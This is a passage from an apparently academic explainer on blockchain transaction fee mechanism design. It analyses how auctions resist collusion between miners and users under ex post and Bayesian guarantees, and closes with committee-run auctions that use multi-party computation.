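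The winner must pay her full bid, because whenever she pays less, the miner can profit by colluding with another user. Suppose the burned reserve is 2 and a user who bids 10 pays 7, so the miner keeps 5. If a second user values the place at 8, the miner can have that user outbid the first. The miner and the second user then have a joint utility of 8 − 2 = 6, compared with 5 if they are honest.

The paper suggests that UIC may matter less if ordinary users rely on software to estimate fees. But in this result, as in the earlier one for first-price auctions, the honest bid is the user's true value. Giving up UIC therefore protects against collusion only if users bid their full values, which they have a reason not to do.

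A non-truthful mechanism can also pass UIC, MIC and OCA-proofness together, even when the block is full. The free auction with bids below 1, described above, is an example, but Chung and colleagues built it to probe the definition and do not recommend using it in practice.

### Letting the reference strategy do more

Chung and colleagues show that a solution is also possible if the reference strategy may either coordinate the users' bids or give each user more than one bid.

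If users may coordinate, the burned posted price with a random choice passes, because the 3-bidder in the opening example can stay out under the reference strategy. But the miner and the 10-bidder can gain by excluding the 3-bidder without his agreement, so the mechanism still fails 1-SCP.

If users may submit more than one bid, a truthful mechanism can pass without coordination. Suppose the price is 2, the protocol burns it, and an honest user bids her value. Under the reference strategy, each user with a value $v$ of at least 2 instead submits two bids, 2 and $2/v$. Users with values of 10 and 3 submit the pairs (2, 0.2) and (2, 0.67). The miner can work out their values from these pairs and choose the user with the value of 10. When the miner sees ordinary bids above 2, it chooses among them at random.

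No user has a reason to use the code on her own. If everyone else uses it, a single honest bid above 2 is certain to get a place. The mechanism therefore passes UIC, and it passes MIC because the miner always earns nothing. Under the relaxed test, the users' coded bids count as the reference strategy, even though each user would rather bid honestly.

### Charging for fake bids that lose

The impossibility proofs assume that a losing fake bid costs nothing, although the bidder may have to pay a fee for it in a later block. Chung and Shi add this cost to the tests. If a bid of $b$ loses and its true value is $v<b$, they subtract $\gamma(b-v)$ from the payoff of the player who submitted it, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The player expects to pay the full bid later when $\gamma=1$, and setting $\gamma=0$ gives the original tests.

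Their *burning second-price auction* passes UIC, MIC and c-SCP under this measure for any positive $\gamma$. In the simplest version, with $\gamma=1$ and $c=1$, a block might include bids of 10, 8 and 5 and confirm the top two. Both winners pay 5. The miner receives 5, the amount of the losing bid, and the protocol burns the other 5.

A fake bid of 7.99 would now raise the miner's revenue by 2.99 but cost it 7.99 later. Paying the 5-bidder to bid 7.99 would also raise revenue by 2.99, but the overbid would cost the same amount. If the miner instead colluded with one winner and dropped the 5-bidder, the price would fall to zero, and the miner would lose the 5 that the winner saved.

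If the miner colluded with both winners, the winners would save 10 and the miner would lose only 5. To withstand larger coalitions, in which the miner colludes with up to $c$ users, the auction selects bids at random from the $k$ highest and confirms only $\gamma k/c$ of them, rounded down. It also pays the miner only a fraction $\gamma$ of the sum of the price-setting bids. With $k=20$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $c=2$, it confirms five bids.

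The protection therefore uses up much of the scarce space, and as $\gamma$ approaches zero the auction confirms nothing. Some of this loss is unavoidable. Chung and Shi show that even at $\gamma=1$, a mechanism that passes UIC and 2-SCP and sometimes confirms two bids must use randomness. They also show that no useful mechanism that must confirm every transaction in the block can pass UIC and 1-SCP.

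The right value of $\gamma$ depends on the chain. Chung and Shi suggest estimating it from past data, but note that on some blockchains a sender may be able to make a transaction expire after a given block, in which case a fake bid cannot cost anything once it expires.

### Allowing small gains

A designer can also accept a mechanism that leaves only small gains from deviating. With an additive slack of ε, a mechanism passes a test if no deviation raises the relevant utility by more than ε.

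This weakens the zero-revenue theorem. If a mechanism passes UIC and 1-SCP with slack ε, and a user raises her bid from $r$ to $r'$, the two conditions together give

$$\mu(r')-\mu(r)\;\le\;(r'-r)\,[x(r')-x(r)]+2\varepsilon .$$

Without slack, we could divide the distance from 0 to a bid of $b$ into more and more steps, as Goldberg and Hartline did, until the bound on the miner's gain shrank to zero. With a slack of $\varepsilon$, each step adds $2\varepsilon$ to the bound. With $n$ equal steps, the bid can add at most $b/n+2n\varepsilon$ to the miner's revenue, and the best choice of $n$ gives a bound of about $2\sqrt{2b\varepsilon}$. For a bid of 10 and a slack of 0.001, this is about 0.28.

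Slack also allows a limited block to confirm some transactions. Suppose no user values a place at more than 100 and the slack is 0.1. The miner fills the block at random, and the software confirms each included transaction for free with probability 0.001. Favouring one user raises her expected utility by at most 0.1, so the mechanism passes 1-SCP with this slack. It also passes UIC and MIC. But each place produces at most 0.1 in value on average, even if users would pay 100 for it.

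The crowd argument shows why it is hard to do better. Suppose a mechanism pays the miner nothing, and a bid of 5 wins with probability $x$ in some situation. If a huge crowd of users with values of 100 arrives, most of them have almost no chance of winning. The miner can let one of these users take over the bid of 5, which gains her at least $95x$. This gain stays within the slack of 0.1 only if $x$ is at most about 0.001.

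Shi, Chung and Wu (2023), in *What Can Cryptography Do for Decentralized Mechanism Design?*, prove a general limit for mechanisms without cryptography. With $k$ places and a slack of $\varepsilon$, the joint utility of the miner and all users is at most of order $k^3\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The main term does not grow with the users' values, so if places become much more valuable while the slack stays the same, the mechanism can deliver only a shrinking share of that value.

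## How many colluders does it take to break a mechanism?

The *c* in c-SCP is the number of users who may join the miner, and a designer has to decide how many to guard against. Small rings are a more realistic threat than large ones, because each extra member might cheat or report the others and wants a share of the profit. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* cites several studies of real cartels in which small rings were more common. Blockchain rings also have little time to organise. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*, so a ring that forms around one block has to find its members, agree on bids and submit them within that interval.

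A small ring can still do a lot of damage. Das and colleagues estimated in 2022 that sellers had earned at least $13 million in auctions of digital collectibles by having accomplices bid without meaning to win.

For a broad class of mechanisms, if some ring, however large, can break the mechanism, then the miner and two users can break it too. The difficulty of organising a large ring therefore does not protect these mechanisms.

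### An auction that resists one user but not two

The discount auction of Chung and colleagues, described above, shows why it is not enough to test for collusion between the miner and one user. The auction charges each winner 8 if there are at most ten winners and 4 if there are more, and burns the payments. To choose the number of winners, the software finds the largest $t$ for which at least $t$ bids are above the price for $t$ winners, and confirms every bid above that price.

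Suppose ten users value a place at 9 and an eleventh values one at 3. If everyone bids honestly, the ten win at a price of 8 and gain 1 each. If the eleventh user bids 5 instead, eleven bids are above 4, so all eleven users win at a price of 4. The eleventh loses 1, and each of the others gains an extra 4. The eleventh user and any one of the ten can therefore collude and share a net gain of 3, while the other nine benefit without taking part.

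The miner and one user cannot profit by colluding. The user faces a price of 4 if at least ten other bids are above 4, and 8 otherwise, so her own bid does not affect it. A fake bid costs the pair at least as much as it saves them.

### Why two users are enough

*A Small Collusion is All You Need* proves that if a mechanism without randomness passes 2-SCP, it passes c-SCP for every *c*. A designer who has checked 2-SCP for such a mechanism therefore doesn't need to test the miner with three or more users.

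The theorem assumes consistent tie-breaking. A user whose price equals her bid gains nothing by winning, so a mechanism could confirm her or turn her away. Under consistent tie-breaking, this choice must not depend on the losing bids.

The proof starts from a profitable deal for a large group and derives one for two users. The smaller deal may arise only when users have other values, but the mechanism still fails the two-user test, because an ex post test has to hold for all possible values.

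We can assume the colluders' planned bids are in the same order as their values. A mechanism that passes 2-SCP must confirm the highest bids, since otherwise two users could profit by swapping bids. A group therefore loses nothing by giving its highest planned bids to the members with the highest values.

Now let the colluders change their bids one at a time. Before each step, pretend that the current bids are everyone's true values, and ask whether the group would gain from the next change alone. Suppose member $i$ moves from $b_i$ to $b'_i$. Let $w_i^{\text{own}}$ be 1 if she wins right after her own move and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i^{\text{end}}$ be the same for the end of the whole sequence. Then

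$$\text{sum of the step gains}=\text{group's gain}+\sum_i (b'_i-b_i)\,(w_i^{\text{end}}-w_i^{\text{own}}).$$

The last sum corrects for treating each new bid as a true value. If this sum is nonnegative, the step gains add up to at least the group's gain, so at least one step is profitable.

The sum could be negative only because of a member who lowers her bid and wins at the end but loses right after her move, or one who raises her bid and loses at the end but wins right after her move. To prevent both, the proof fixes the order of the moves:

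1. Members who raise their bids and win at the end move first, starting with the highest bidder.
2. Everyone who lowers her bid moves next, starting with the lowest bidder.
3. Members who raise their bids and lose at the end move last, again starting with the highest.

This works because when a colluder raises her bid in a mechanism that passes 2-SCP, either she wins or everyone who was already winning still wins. So no one in the last group ever wins during that stage, because otherwise someone in that group would still be winning at the end, and they all lose. Consistent tie-breaking then ensures that these losing bids do not change the number of winners. A symmetric argument shows that members who lower their bids and win at the end also win right after lowering them.

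An example shows why the order matters. Suppose a block has two places, and the two highest bidders both win if their bids add up to at least 16. The lower bidder pays her bid, the higher bidder pays the average of the two bids, and the protocol burns the payments. Two users each value a place at 8. If they bid honestly, they pay 8 each and gain nothing. If they bid 10 and 6, they pay 8 and 6, and gain 2 in total.

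If the first user raises her bid before the second lowers his, the bids become 10 and 8 and the payments 9 and 8, so this step loses 1. Lowering the second bid to 6 then cuts the total payment from 17 to 14, a gain of 3, so the two steps together gain 2. Two users whose true values were 10 and 8 could also gain 3 by taking only the second step.

If the second user moves first, the bids of 8 and 6 total only 14, so nobody wins. Raising the first bid to 10 then gives both users a place, but users with values of 8 and 6 would together pay 14 for places worth 14. Neither step is profitable on its own, although the two steps together are.

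### One mover and one beneficiary

The profitable step changes only one bid, but it might still take several people to compensate the user who changes it. In the paper's example, that user loses 10 while three others gain 4 each. Together the four gain 2, but none of the three gains enough to cover the loss alone.

The proof avoids this by changing the bid only very slightly. Suppose the mover values a place at 5 and would have to pay 15 to win one, which is why she loses 10. A mechanism that passes 2-SCP also passes 1-SCP, so the miner and the mover cannot gain on their own. Their joint utility therefore stays the same as long as her bid keeps losing, or keeps winning. No other user can gain from such a change either, since that user could join the miner and the mover in a profitable deal. The three others must therefore gain their 4 each when the mover's bid crosses 15 and starts to win.

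If a mover with a value of 14.99 bids 15.01, she and the miner together lose only 0.01, while the other three users still gain 4 each. Any one of those gains now covers the loss, so the miner, the mover and one other user have a profitable deal. Goldberg and Hartline's proof for an honest auctioneer also relied on a bidder who hardly cares whether she wins.

### When one user is enough

When a block has a single place, 1-SCP and 2-SCP are the same test, because the miner needs only one partner. Suppose the miner and two users have a profitable deal in which the first user changes her bid so that the second wins. The miner can leave the first user out of the deal, drop her real bid and insert a fake bid equal to the one she would have submitted. The fake bid loses, so the miner pays nothing for it.

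*A Small Collusion is All You Need* left open whether they also coincide for limited blocks with more than one place. An auction in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (Zhang, Park and Wu, 2026), constructed for another purpose, shows that they do not. The two highest bidders win, and each pays the lower of the two winning bids. The miner receives one payment and the protocol burns the other.

Zhang, Park and Wu prove that the auction passes 1-SCP, but a miner can still gain by colluding with two users. Suppose the users value a place at 3 and 2. If they bid honestly, each pays 2 and the protocol burns 2, so the miner and the users have a joint utility of 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. If the second user bids zero instead, both still win, nobody pays anything and the joint utility rises to 5. The miner cannot gain by colluding with the first user alone. A fake bid of zero would also lower the price, but it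 would replace a transaction worth 2, leaving their joint utility at 3.

This auction is not truthful, because the second-highest bidder pays her own bid. In a limited block, no useful mechanism passes both UIC and 1-SCP. In an unlimited block, the discount auction passes both, but *A Small Collusion is All You Need* proves that only the fully burned posted price passes UIC and 2-SCP.

The proof uses the theorem to go from two users to the coalition of everyone. As described above, the total burn can then depend only on the number of winners. Two examples show why the burn per winner cannot change with that number:

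- Suppose the protocol burns 8 for one winner and 14 for two, so that the burn per winner falls. If two users value a place at 7.5, the coalition does best when both win. Each would still win with any bid above 6.5, so by Myerson's lemma each pays 6.5. Their payments of 13 cannot cover a burn of 14.
- Suppose instead that it burns 2 for one winner and 8 for two. If two users value a place at 3, only one should win, because the second would add 6 to the burn. The winner would lose if she bid less than 3, so she pays 3, and the miner keeps 1. But UIC and 1-SCP require the miner to earn nothing.

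### Auditing a mechanism

The theorem reduces the number of coalitions an auditor has to examine. A hundred users form 4,950 pairs but more than $10^{30}$ groups. The argument about the mover also gives a quick check. If a mechanism passes 2-SCP and uses no randomness, an honest user's utility cannot depend on anyone else's bid. Otherwise, one user could profit by bribing another to change her bid. The second-price auction, the discount auction and the auction with two winners all fail this check. A first-price auction passes if the honest bid is the true value, because an honest user's utility is then always zero.

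If a mechanism passes 2-SCP when users can only change their own bids, it also passes when the miner can add and drop bids, so an auditor who tests pairs can also ignore the miner's power to do so. This holds for fake bids because a user who values a place at zero could submit the same bid, and the test already covers a coalition with such a user.

This shortcut does not work when the miner colludes with only one user. In a second-price auction that burns all payments, the miner can help a winner by dropping the losing bid that sets her price. An auditor who considered only changed bids would miss this deal if the coalition were just the miner and the winner, but would find it if the loser also joined, because she could withdraw her own bid.

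An audit can be hard even with only pairs to check. An auditor who has a table of the outcomes for every possible combination of bids can compare every two entries, but such a table soon becomes enormous. The paper proves that deciding whether a mechanism passes 2-SCP is coNP-complete when there is a single place and the mechanism is described by a compact logical circuit. A profitable deal is therefore easy to verify once found, but no efficient general method is known for showing that none exists.

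An auditor who tolerates small gains cannot rely on testing only pairs of bidders. Suppose the discount auction charged 8 for up to 1,000 winners and 7.99 for more, and 1,000 users were already winning. A pair could gain at most 0.01 by bringing in one extra winner, which an auditor might dismiss. If all 1,000 winners colluded with the extra one, their combined gain would be almost 10.

### Where size still matters

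The theorem shows that two users can profit from a deal in some situation, but not necessarily the one the colluders are in. The mover who loses 10 needs all three partners if her value is 5. A large ring may therefore be the only one that can profit in one situation, even though a pair could break the mechanism in another.

The theorem also does not cover how colluders find each other, learn each other's values or enforce a deal. According to the paper, once they are in contact, two extra rounds of messages are enough, one for the users to tell the miner their values and one for the miner to tell them what to bid. But this leaves the miner with all the bargaining power, and users who want to negotiate their shares may need more time than a 12-second interval allows.

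The proof also fails without consistent tie-breaking. In the paper's counterexample, nobody wins unless at least two bids reach 8. If the highest bid is below 10, it wins and pays its full amount. If it is 10 or more, every bid of at least 8 wins at a price of 6.5. The protocol burns all payments. Users with values of 10 and 1 gain nothing if they bid honestly, but if they bid 9 and 8, the first wins at a price of 9 and gains 1. Neither change is profitable on its own. This deal needs only two users, so it does not contradict the theorem's conclusion. It is an open question whether an auction without consistent tie-breaking can resist every pair but fail against a larger group.

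The theorem does not cover randomised mechanisms either, and their design can depend on the number of colluders, as in Chung and Shi's burning second-price auction. The number also matters when bids are hidden, because resisting two users is then much harder than resisting one.

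## What is the difference between an ex post and an ex ante guarantee?

In the tests described so far, colluders see every other bid before they act. Real colluders often know less, and a mechanism that fails against fully informed players may still be safe against players who have to guess the other bids. A Bayesian test requires only this weaker safety.

### The two requirements

Let $C$ be a coalition, which may be a single user, the miner alone, or the miner with some users. Write $v_C$ for its members' true values, $b_{-C}$ for the outsiders' bids, $d$ for any deviation open to the coalition, and $U_C$ for its joint utility. The ex post requirement is

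$$U_C(\text{honest};\,v_C,b_{-C})\;\ge\;U_C(d;\,v_C,b_{-C})\quad\text{for every } v_C,\ b_{-C}\text{ and } d.$$

For the Bayesian requirement, suppose that the outsiders bid honestly and that their values are independent draws from a known distribution $D$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{b_{-C}\sim D}\big[U_C(\text{honest};\,v_C,b_{-C})\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{b_{-C}\sim D}\big[U_C(d;\,v_C,b_{-C})\big]\quad\text{for every } v_C\text{ and } d.$$

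Wu and colleagues use essentially these definitions. Only the outsiders' values are random, and honesty has to be best whatever the members' own values are.

The ex post requirement implies the Bayesian one. If honesty does at least as well as a deviation $d$ against every possible set of outside bids, it also does at least as well on average. The reverse is not true, because a deviation may gain against some bids and lose more against others.

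This difference exists only because the coalition must choose $d$ before it sees $b_{-C}$. A coalition that saw those bids first would deviate only when it was profitable, so it would gain on average if it had any real chance of gaining. Wu and colleagues conclude that on an ordinary blockchain, where the miner sees the bids before building the block, a Bayesian guarantee has to be an ex post one.

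The requirements also make different assumptions about outsiders. The ex post test must hold even if their bids are foolish or dishonest. The Bayesian test assumes that they bid honestly, so passing it makes honesty an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by being the only one to deviate. Honesty may no longer be the best strategy if others deviate too.

With a slack of 0.1, an ex post guarantee limits the coalition's gain to 0.1 against every set of bids. A Bayesian guarantee with the same slack limits only the average gain, so the coalition might still gain 100 in one auction out of a thousand.

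### Ex ante, interim and ex post

Economists classify guarantees by what the players know when they decide. Ex post, they know everyone's values or bids. At the interim stage, each player knows her own value but not the others'. Ex ante, players don't yet know even their own values.

In this vocabulary, the Bayesian test is an interim test, because honesty has to be best for each possible $v_C$. Pan and colleagues use "ex-interim" for a bidder's payoff averaged over her rivals' values but not her own. Economists use "ex ante" only for a deal that the members make before they know their values. Here, though, an ex ante guarantee means one that passes the Bayesian test.

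The economists' ex ante test is weaker still, because it averages over the members' values as well. This makes little difference if the deal can specify a bid for each value a member might have. The best such plan uses the best bid for each value, so it gains on average if the best bid gains for any value that has a chance of occurring. The tests give different results when a member has to promise a particular bid before she learns her value.

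### A reserve price of 0.5

Suppose a block has one place, and the blockchain sells it in a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5. The highest bidder wins if she bids at least 0.5, and pays the second-highest bid or 0.5, whichever is higher. The protocol burns none of the payment. Users' values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

Users have no reason to lie in this auction, even if they have seen the other bids, so it passes both versions of UIC.

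The miner's best strategy depends on the bids it has seen. If it sees a lone bid of 0.9, it can add a fake bid of 0.89 and earn 0.89 instead of 0.5, so the auction fails ex post MIC.

Now suppose there is still only one user, but the miner must choose its fake bid $f$ without seeing hers. A fake bid below 0.5 changes nothing. With a higher one, the user wins only if her value is above $f$, which happens with probability $1-f$, and she then pays $f$. If the fake bid wins, the miner pays itself and earns nothing. Its expected revenue is

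$$f(1-f),$$

which is 0.25 at $f=0.5$ and falls from there. A blind fake bid of 0.89 earns only about 0.10 on average. An honest miner earns 0.5 half the time, which is also 0.25, so it has no reason to cheat.

The same holds with more users, because a fake bid works like a higher reserve price. Raising the reserve from $r$ to $r+\delta$, where $\delta$ is tiny, matters only when all users but one have values below $r$. The remaining user's value is then above the new reserve with probability about $1-r$, and the miner gains $\delta$. With probability $\delta$ her value lies between the old reserve and the new one, and the miner loses $r$. The expected change is about $\delta(1-2r)$, which is never positive when $r$ is at least 0.5. The auction therefore passes Bayesian MIC for any number of users.

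It still fails Bayesian SCP. Suppose the miner colludes with a user who values the place at 0.3, and there is one honest rival whose bid they cannot see. The table shows the coalition's joint utility.

| The colluding user bids | Rival's value below 0.5 | Rival's value above 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (honest) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |

If everyone is honest, the place stays empty half the time. If the colluding user bids 0.5 instead, she takes the place in those cases. She pays 0.5 for something worth 0.3 to her, but the money goes to the miner, who can refund it. A bid of 0.65 does even better because it wins more often and raises the price for the rival, which brings the average joint payoff of the user and miner to about 0.42.

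Burning the reserve would stop this user, since taking an empty place would then cost the coalition 0.5. But a user with a value of 0.6 could still gain by colluding with the miner. Together they would expect 0.10 if both were honest and 0.14 if she bid 0.8, mainly because the rival would pay more when he won.

The example also shows how the economists' ex ante test differs from the interim one. Suppose the colluding user must promise a bid of 0.5 before she learns her value. The coalition gains if her value is 0.3 but loses if it is 0.9, because she will then often lose a place worth more to her than her rival pays for it. Averaged over all her possible values, the promise leaves the joint utility unchanged at 0.5. A promise to bid 0.75 would raise the average to about 0.56, so the auction fails even this weaker test.

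### Public bids and sealed bids

The ex post test fits blockchains that keep pending transactions in a public list. The miner reads the list before choosing what to include, and a user who waits until the last moment can read it too. Zhang and colleagues use ex post definitions for this reason. They use these definitions even for auctions run by a committee of miners, and assume that colluders choose their bids after seeing the honest bids, so that the guarantee does not depend on secrecy.

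The Bayesian test fits sealed bids. Bidders can seal their own bids with a cryptographic commitment. Each bidder publishes her bid in a form that nobody can read or change, then reveals it once bidding has closed. A committee can also keep the bids secret while it computes the result.

Ordinary users are often somewhere in between, because they may see some pending transactions but not those that arrive later or travel through private channels. For this reason, Gafni and Yaish (2022), in *Discrete & Bayesian Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, consider dominant-strategy truthfulness too strong a requirement for users. Wu and colleagues disagree, because on a blockchain without hidden bids a strategic user can act after the honest ones. In their view, Bayesian results about users matter only if something like a committee hides the bids.

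A designer who doesn't know what colluders will see can look for a mechanism that passes the ex post test, because it will also pass the Bayesian test for every distribution. An impossibility theorem is stronger if it shows that no mechanism can pass even the Bayesian test, since that rules out more than a proof about the ex post test. Shi and colleagues obtain the stronger version of both kinds of result for committee-run auctions. Their mechanisms remain safe even if the other bids leak before the coalition acts, and their impossibility results don't depend on such a leak.

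### When beliefs are wrong or values move together

An ex post guarantee doesn't depend on beliefs about other people's values, but a Bayesian guarantee can fail if the assumed distribution is wrong. Suppose the designer of the auction above sets the reserve at 0.5, but values are actually spread evenly between 0 and 2. With one user, an honest miner earns 0.5 three-quarters of the time, or 0.375 on average. A miner who knows the real distribution can add a fake bid of 1 without seeing the user's bid. The user will beat it half the time, so the miner earns 0.5 on average. The auction then fails Bayesian MIC, even though its rules are the same and the bids are still secret.

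The auction still passes this test if the designer overestimates bidders' values. If values only reach 0.8, a fake bid above 0.5 loses the miner more than before. The main risk is therefore a sudden increase in demand, which makes estimates from earlier blocks too low.

Some mechanisms leave a margin for such errors. One of Wu and colleagues' committee-run auctions relies on two estimates, the median value and the smallest number of honest users who will take part. In a large auction, the possible gain from cheating is still tiny even if only 70% of that number take part and only 40% of users, instead of half, have values at or above the estimated median.

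Correlation between users' values causes a different problem. Suppose a user's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 when averaged over all blocks, but in one block out of five the market is busy and everyone's value is above 0.8. A miner who notices that the market is busy can, without seeing any bids, add a fake bid of 0.8 at no risk and earn at least 0.8 from a lone user instead of 0.5. The miner's belief when it acts differs from the long-run distribution, even though that distribution is correct.

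A colluding user can supply the same information. If she values a place at 0.9, she and the miner can infer that the market is busy and that every outsider's value is above 0.8. If values were independent, they could infer nothing about anyone else's value from hers. *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Blockchain Transaction Fee Allocation* defines truthfulness using each user's beliefs given her own value, which allows for such inferences, but its results assume independent values. This assumption is still standard. Milionis and Babel (2026) make it in *Bayesian analysis of inclusion transaction fee mechanisms with multiple concurrent proposers*, which studies blockchains where several participants propose transactions for the same block at once.

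A user may also not know how many rivals she has. Pan and colleagues include the number of bidders in her beliefs. This matters for mechanisms whose prices depend on that number, such as their lottery with a rising ticket price.

### Who sees the random draw?

Even in an ex post test, the coalition may not know everything. Wu and colleagues average over the mechanism's random draws in both of their definitions, so the colluders in their ex post test have seen the bids but not the result of a lottery that the mechanism has yet to hold.

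Suppose a block has one place, the price is 0.2, and the protocol burns it. Two users are willing to pay, and the software chooses between them by drawing a number between 0 and 1. It divides this range equally among the bids in order of arrival, so the earlier user wins if the number is below 0.5 and the later user wins if it is above.

The later user can see both bids. If she does not know the number, a fake bid lowers her chance of winning from 1/2 to 1/3, and she may have to pay for the fake, so she is better off without it. Suppose instead she knows that the number will be 0.4. If she does nothing, the earlier user wins. If she adds a fake bid after her own, her bid becomes the middle of three, which wins for any number between 1/3 and 2/3, and she pays nothing for the fake.

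A mechanism is safe against colluders who see the random draw only if honesty is best for every possible result of the draw and every set of bids. Chung and colleagues' impossibility theorem for randomised mechanisms, described earlier, relied on colluders being able to see the draw. Gafni and Yaish note that good randomness can be hard to obtain on a blockchain, and consider it an advantage if a fee auction doesn't need any.

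### Relaxing only the users' test

Miners usually see more than users do, so a designer can combine a Bayesian test for users with ex post tests for the miner. Gafni and Yaish use this combination to defend the first-price auction.

In a first-price auction with two users, one place and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each user bids half her value in equilibrium. If her rival does this, his bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a user with value $v$ who bids $b$ wins with probability $2b$. Her expected gain is $2b(v-b)$, which is highest at $b=v/2$. With $n$ users, the equilibrium bid is $(n-1)/n$ of the value.

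Gafni and Yaish turn this into a truthful mechanism, the *shading auction*. Users report their true values, and the winners pay what they would have bid in the equilibrium of the first-price auction. The mechanism passes UIC only in the Bayesian sense. A user with a value of 0.9 who beats one rival pays 0.45. If she knew her rival had reported 0.5, she would report 0.51 and pay about 0.26.

Gafni and Yaish count the shading auction, like the first-price auction itself, as passing MIC and OCA-proofness ex post.

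Gafni and Yaish acknowledge a weak point in the result for MIC, which is that the price depends on the number of users. Suppose the values are 0.9 and 0.5, and the miner adds eight fake reports of zero. The software then counts ten users and charges the winner 0.81 instead of 0.45. In an actual first-price auction, users shade their own bids, and the miner cannot change them afterwards. Gafni and Yaish regard the shading auction mainly as a convenient way to analyse that equilibrium. To use it in practice, a blockchain would need a committee to run it or a list of pending transactions that everyone can see.

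Unlike the burned posted price, this auction pays the miner well. Gafni and Yaish show that, for a broad class of distributions, an auction with $n$ users and $k$ places earns at least $(n-k)/n$ of the best possible auction's revenue. With 300 users and 100 places, this is two-thirds. With the same numbers and values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the miner's expected revenue is about 80% of the winners' expected total value.

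Adding a reserve price would not increase this revenue, because OCA-proofness requires the protocol to burn the reserve. Offering fewer places would sometimes increase it. With four users whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, selling three places earns 0.6 on average, and selling two earns 0.8.

However, as described above, a miner in a first-price auction can profit by giving a place to a colluding user who values it at more than an outsider's reduced bid. Hiding the bids would not prevent such deals. Suppose the colluding user values the only place at 0.6, and she and the miner know only that her one rival will bid half his value. Together they expect 0.52 if they act honestly, but 0.6 if she bids 0.5 and always wins. *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Blockchain Transaction Fee Allocation* also finds that the first-price auction fails 1-SCP when outsiders bid as they would in equilibrium.

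### Keeping side-contract-proofness

That paper looks for a mechanism that is truthful for users in the Bayesian sense, passes 1-SCP even if the miner knows every bid, and still pays the miner. Chung and Shi's zero-revenue theorem rules this out if users must be truthful ex post, because UIC then fixes a user's payment for each set of other bids, and 1-SCP fixes her payment minus the miner's revenue.

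If UIC has to hold only on average, it fixes only a bidder's average payment. If she would ordinarily pay 0.4, the mechanism can charge her 0.5 against some rival bids and 0.3 against others that are equally likely. Because 1-SCP still fixes the difference between her payment and the miner's revenue, the miner receives 0.1 more in the first case than if she had bid zero, and 0.1 less in the second. She cannot exploit this because she does not know which case she is in. The miner knows, but cannot gain by telling her, because any change in her payment changes the miner's revenue by the same amount.

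In ordinary auctions, relaxing truthfulness in this way gains the seller nothing, because for any Bayesian truthful auction there is a dominant-strategy truthful one that gives every bidder the same expected payoff. On a blockchain, the relaxed test still does not increase the total that users pay on average, but it lets the protocol burn less of that total. Pan and colleagues find that the equivalence also fails when an auction must resist false names, which explains why their ticket lottery is possible only under a Bayesian test.

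The paper's mechanism for a single place is a lottery that favours high bids. A user who bids $b_i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{m b_i}}{\sum_j e^{m b_j}},$$

where $m$ determines how strongly the lottery favours them. With $m=2$, a bid of 1 beats a bid of 0.5 about 73% of the time. The mechanism then varies the payments as much as it can without charging any winner more than her bid or paying the miner more than the users pay. As the number of users grows, the miner's expected revenue stays above a fixed fraction of the highest possible revenue. The same is true for larger blocks if there are more than about 1.6 users per place.

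The guarantee covers collusion with only one user, and its version of 1-SCP lets the coalition change that user's bid but not add or remove bids. Wu and colleagues object that this is realistic only if a fixed list of registered users can take part. The paper that gives the guarantee addresses some of these other deviations separately. It shows that if a miner adds or deletes a small share of the bids, its relative gain is at most proportional to that share raised to the power 4/3. If the miner tampers with an eighth as many bids, this limit falls to a sixteenth of its previous value.

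The paper also proves that small gains of this kind are unavoidable. If a mechanism passes Bayesian UIC, 1-SCP and strict MIC, the miner's expected revenue must be zero. In the example, the extra 0.1 and the missing 0.1 cancel out, so the miner's average revenue is the same as if the user had bid zero. But the miner can add a bid of zero itself at no cost. Under strict MIC, this must not raise its revenue, so it can earn no more from $n$ users than from $n-1$. Repeating the argument removes the users one by one, and with no users the miner earns nothing.

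## What does hiding the bids make possible?

When bids are sealed, a coalition must act without seeing other users' bids. But a miner who cannot read the bids can still leave some out of the block, so Shi and colleagues propose an auction that no single miner controls. In their MPC-assisted model, a committee of miners runs the auction by multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a result from data that none of them can read.

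### How a committee runs an auction

A user splits her bid into pieces and gives one to each member of the committee. With two members, she could split a bid of 7 into a random number, such as 52, and a second number, 55, chosen so that the last two digits of the sum are 07. Neither member learns anything about the bid from one piece, but they can still calculate with the pieces. If each member adds the pieces received from two users, the two totals are pieces of the sum of the two bids. More elaborate versions of this method can carry out any auction. The members reveal only which bids won, what each winner pays and what the miners earn. The miners share this revenue in proportion to their computing power or their deposits.

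The committee restricts colluders in two ways that an ordinary blockchain does not:

- secrecy: players choose their bids before they see anyone else's;
- enforcement: once the bids are in, nobody can leave one out or change the result.

Players can still lie about their values, stay out, or add fake bids under extra names.

A coalition in this model has some share of the miners and up to *c* users. If most miners are honest, the committee always produces a result. A dishonest majority could stop the computation, but then there would be no block and the coalition would earn nothing. Shi and colleagues conclude that their theorems hold for any share of colluding miners. This conclusion is based only on gains from the auction, so it does not cover someone who would profit from delaying a block.

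### Safe against one colluding user

Shi and colleagues' main mechanism for a limited block is a burned posted price with a random draw. The committee draws the winners from everyone who bids at least the price, and the protocol burns what they pay. On an ordinary blockchain the mechanism fails 1-SCP because the miner can pick a colluding user instead of drawing at random, as in the earlier example with one place, a price of 2 and users with values of 10 and 3.

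When a committee makes the draw, the miners and the 10-bidder cannot do this. The miners always earn nothing, so the coalition's joint utility is the 10-bidder's own, and she cannot raise it. If she stays out, she gets nothing. A fake bid of 2 or more would lower her chance of winning, and she might have to pay for it. The same reasoning works for any values, so the mechanism passes UIC, MIC and 1-SCP.

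The proof is ex post, so the mechanism works because the committee enforces the draw, not because it hides the bids. Encryption alone would not be enough, because if one miner still chose among encrypted bids, the 10-bidder could tell the miner which one was hers, and the miner could include it without reading the others. The result of the draw must still stay unknown until bidding closes, as explained above.

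### Why two colluding users defeat it

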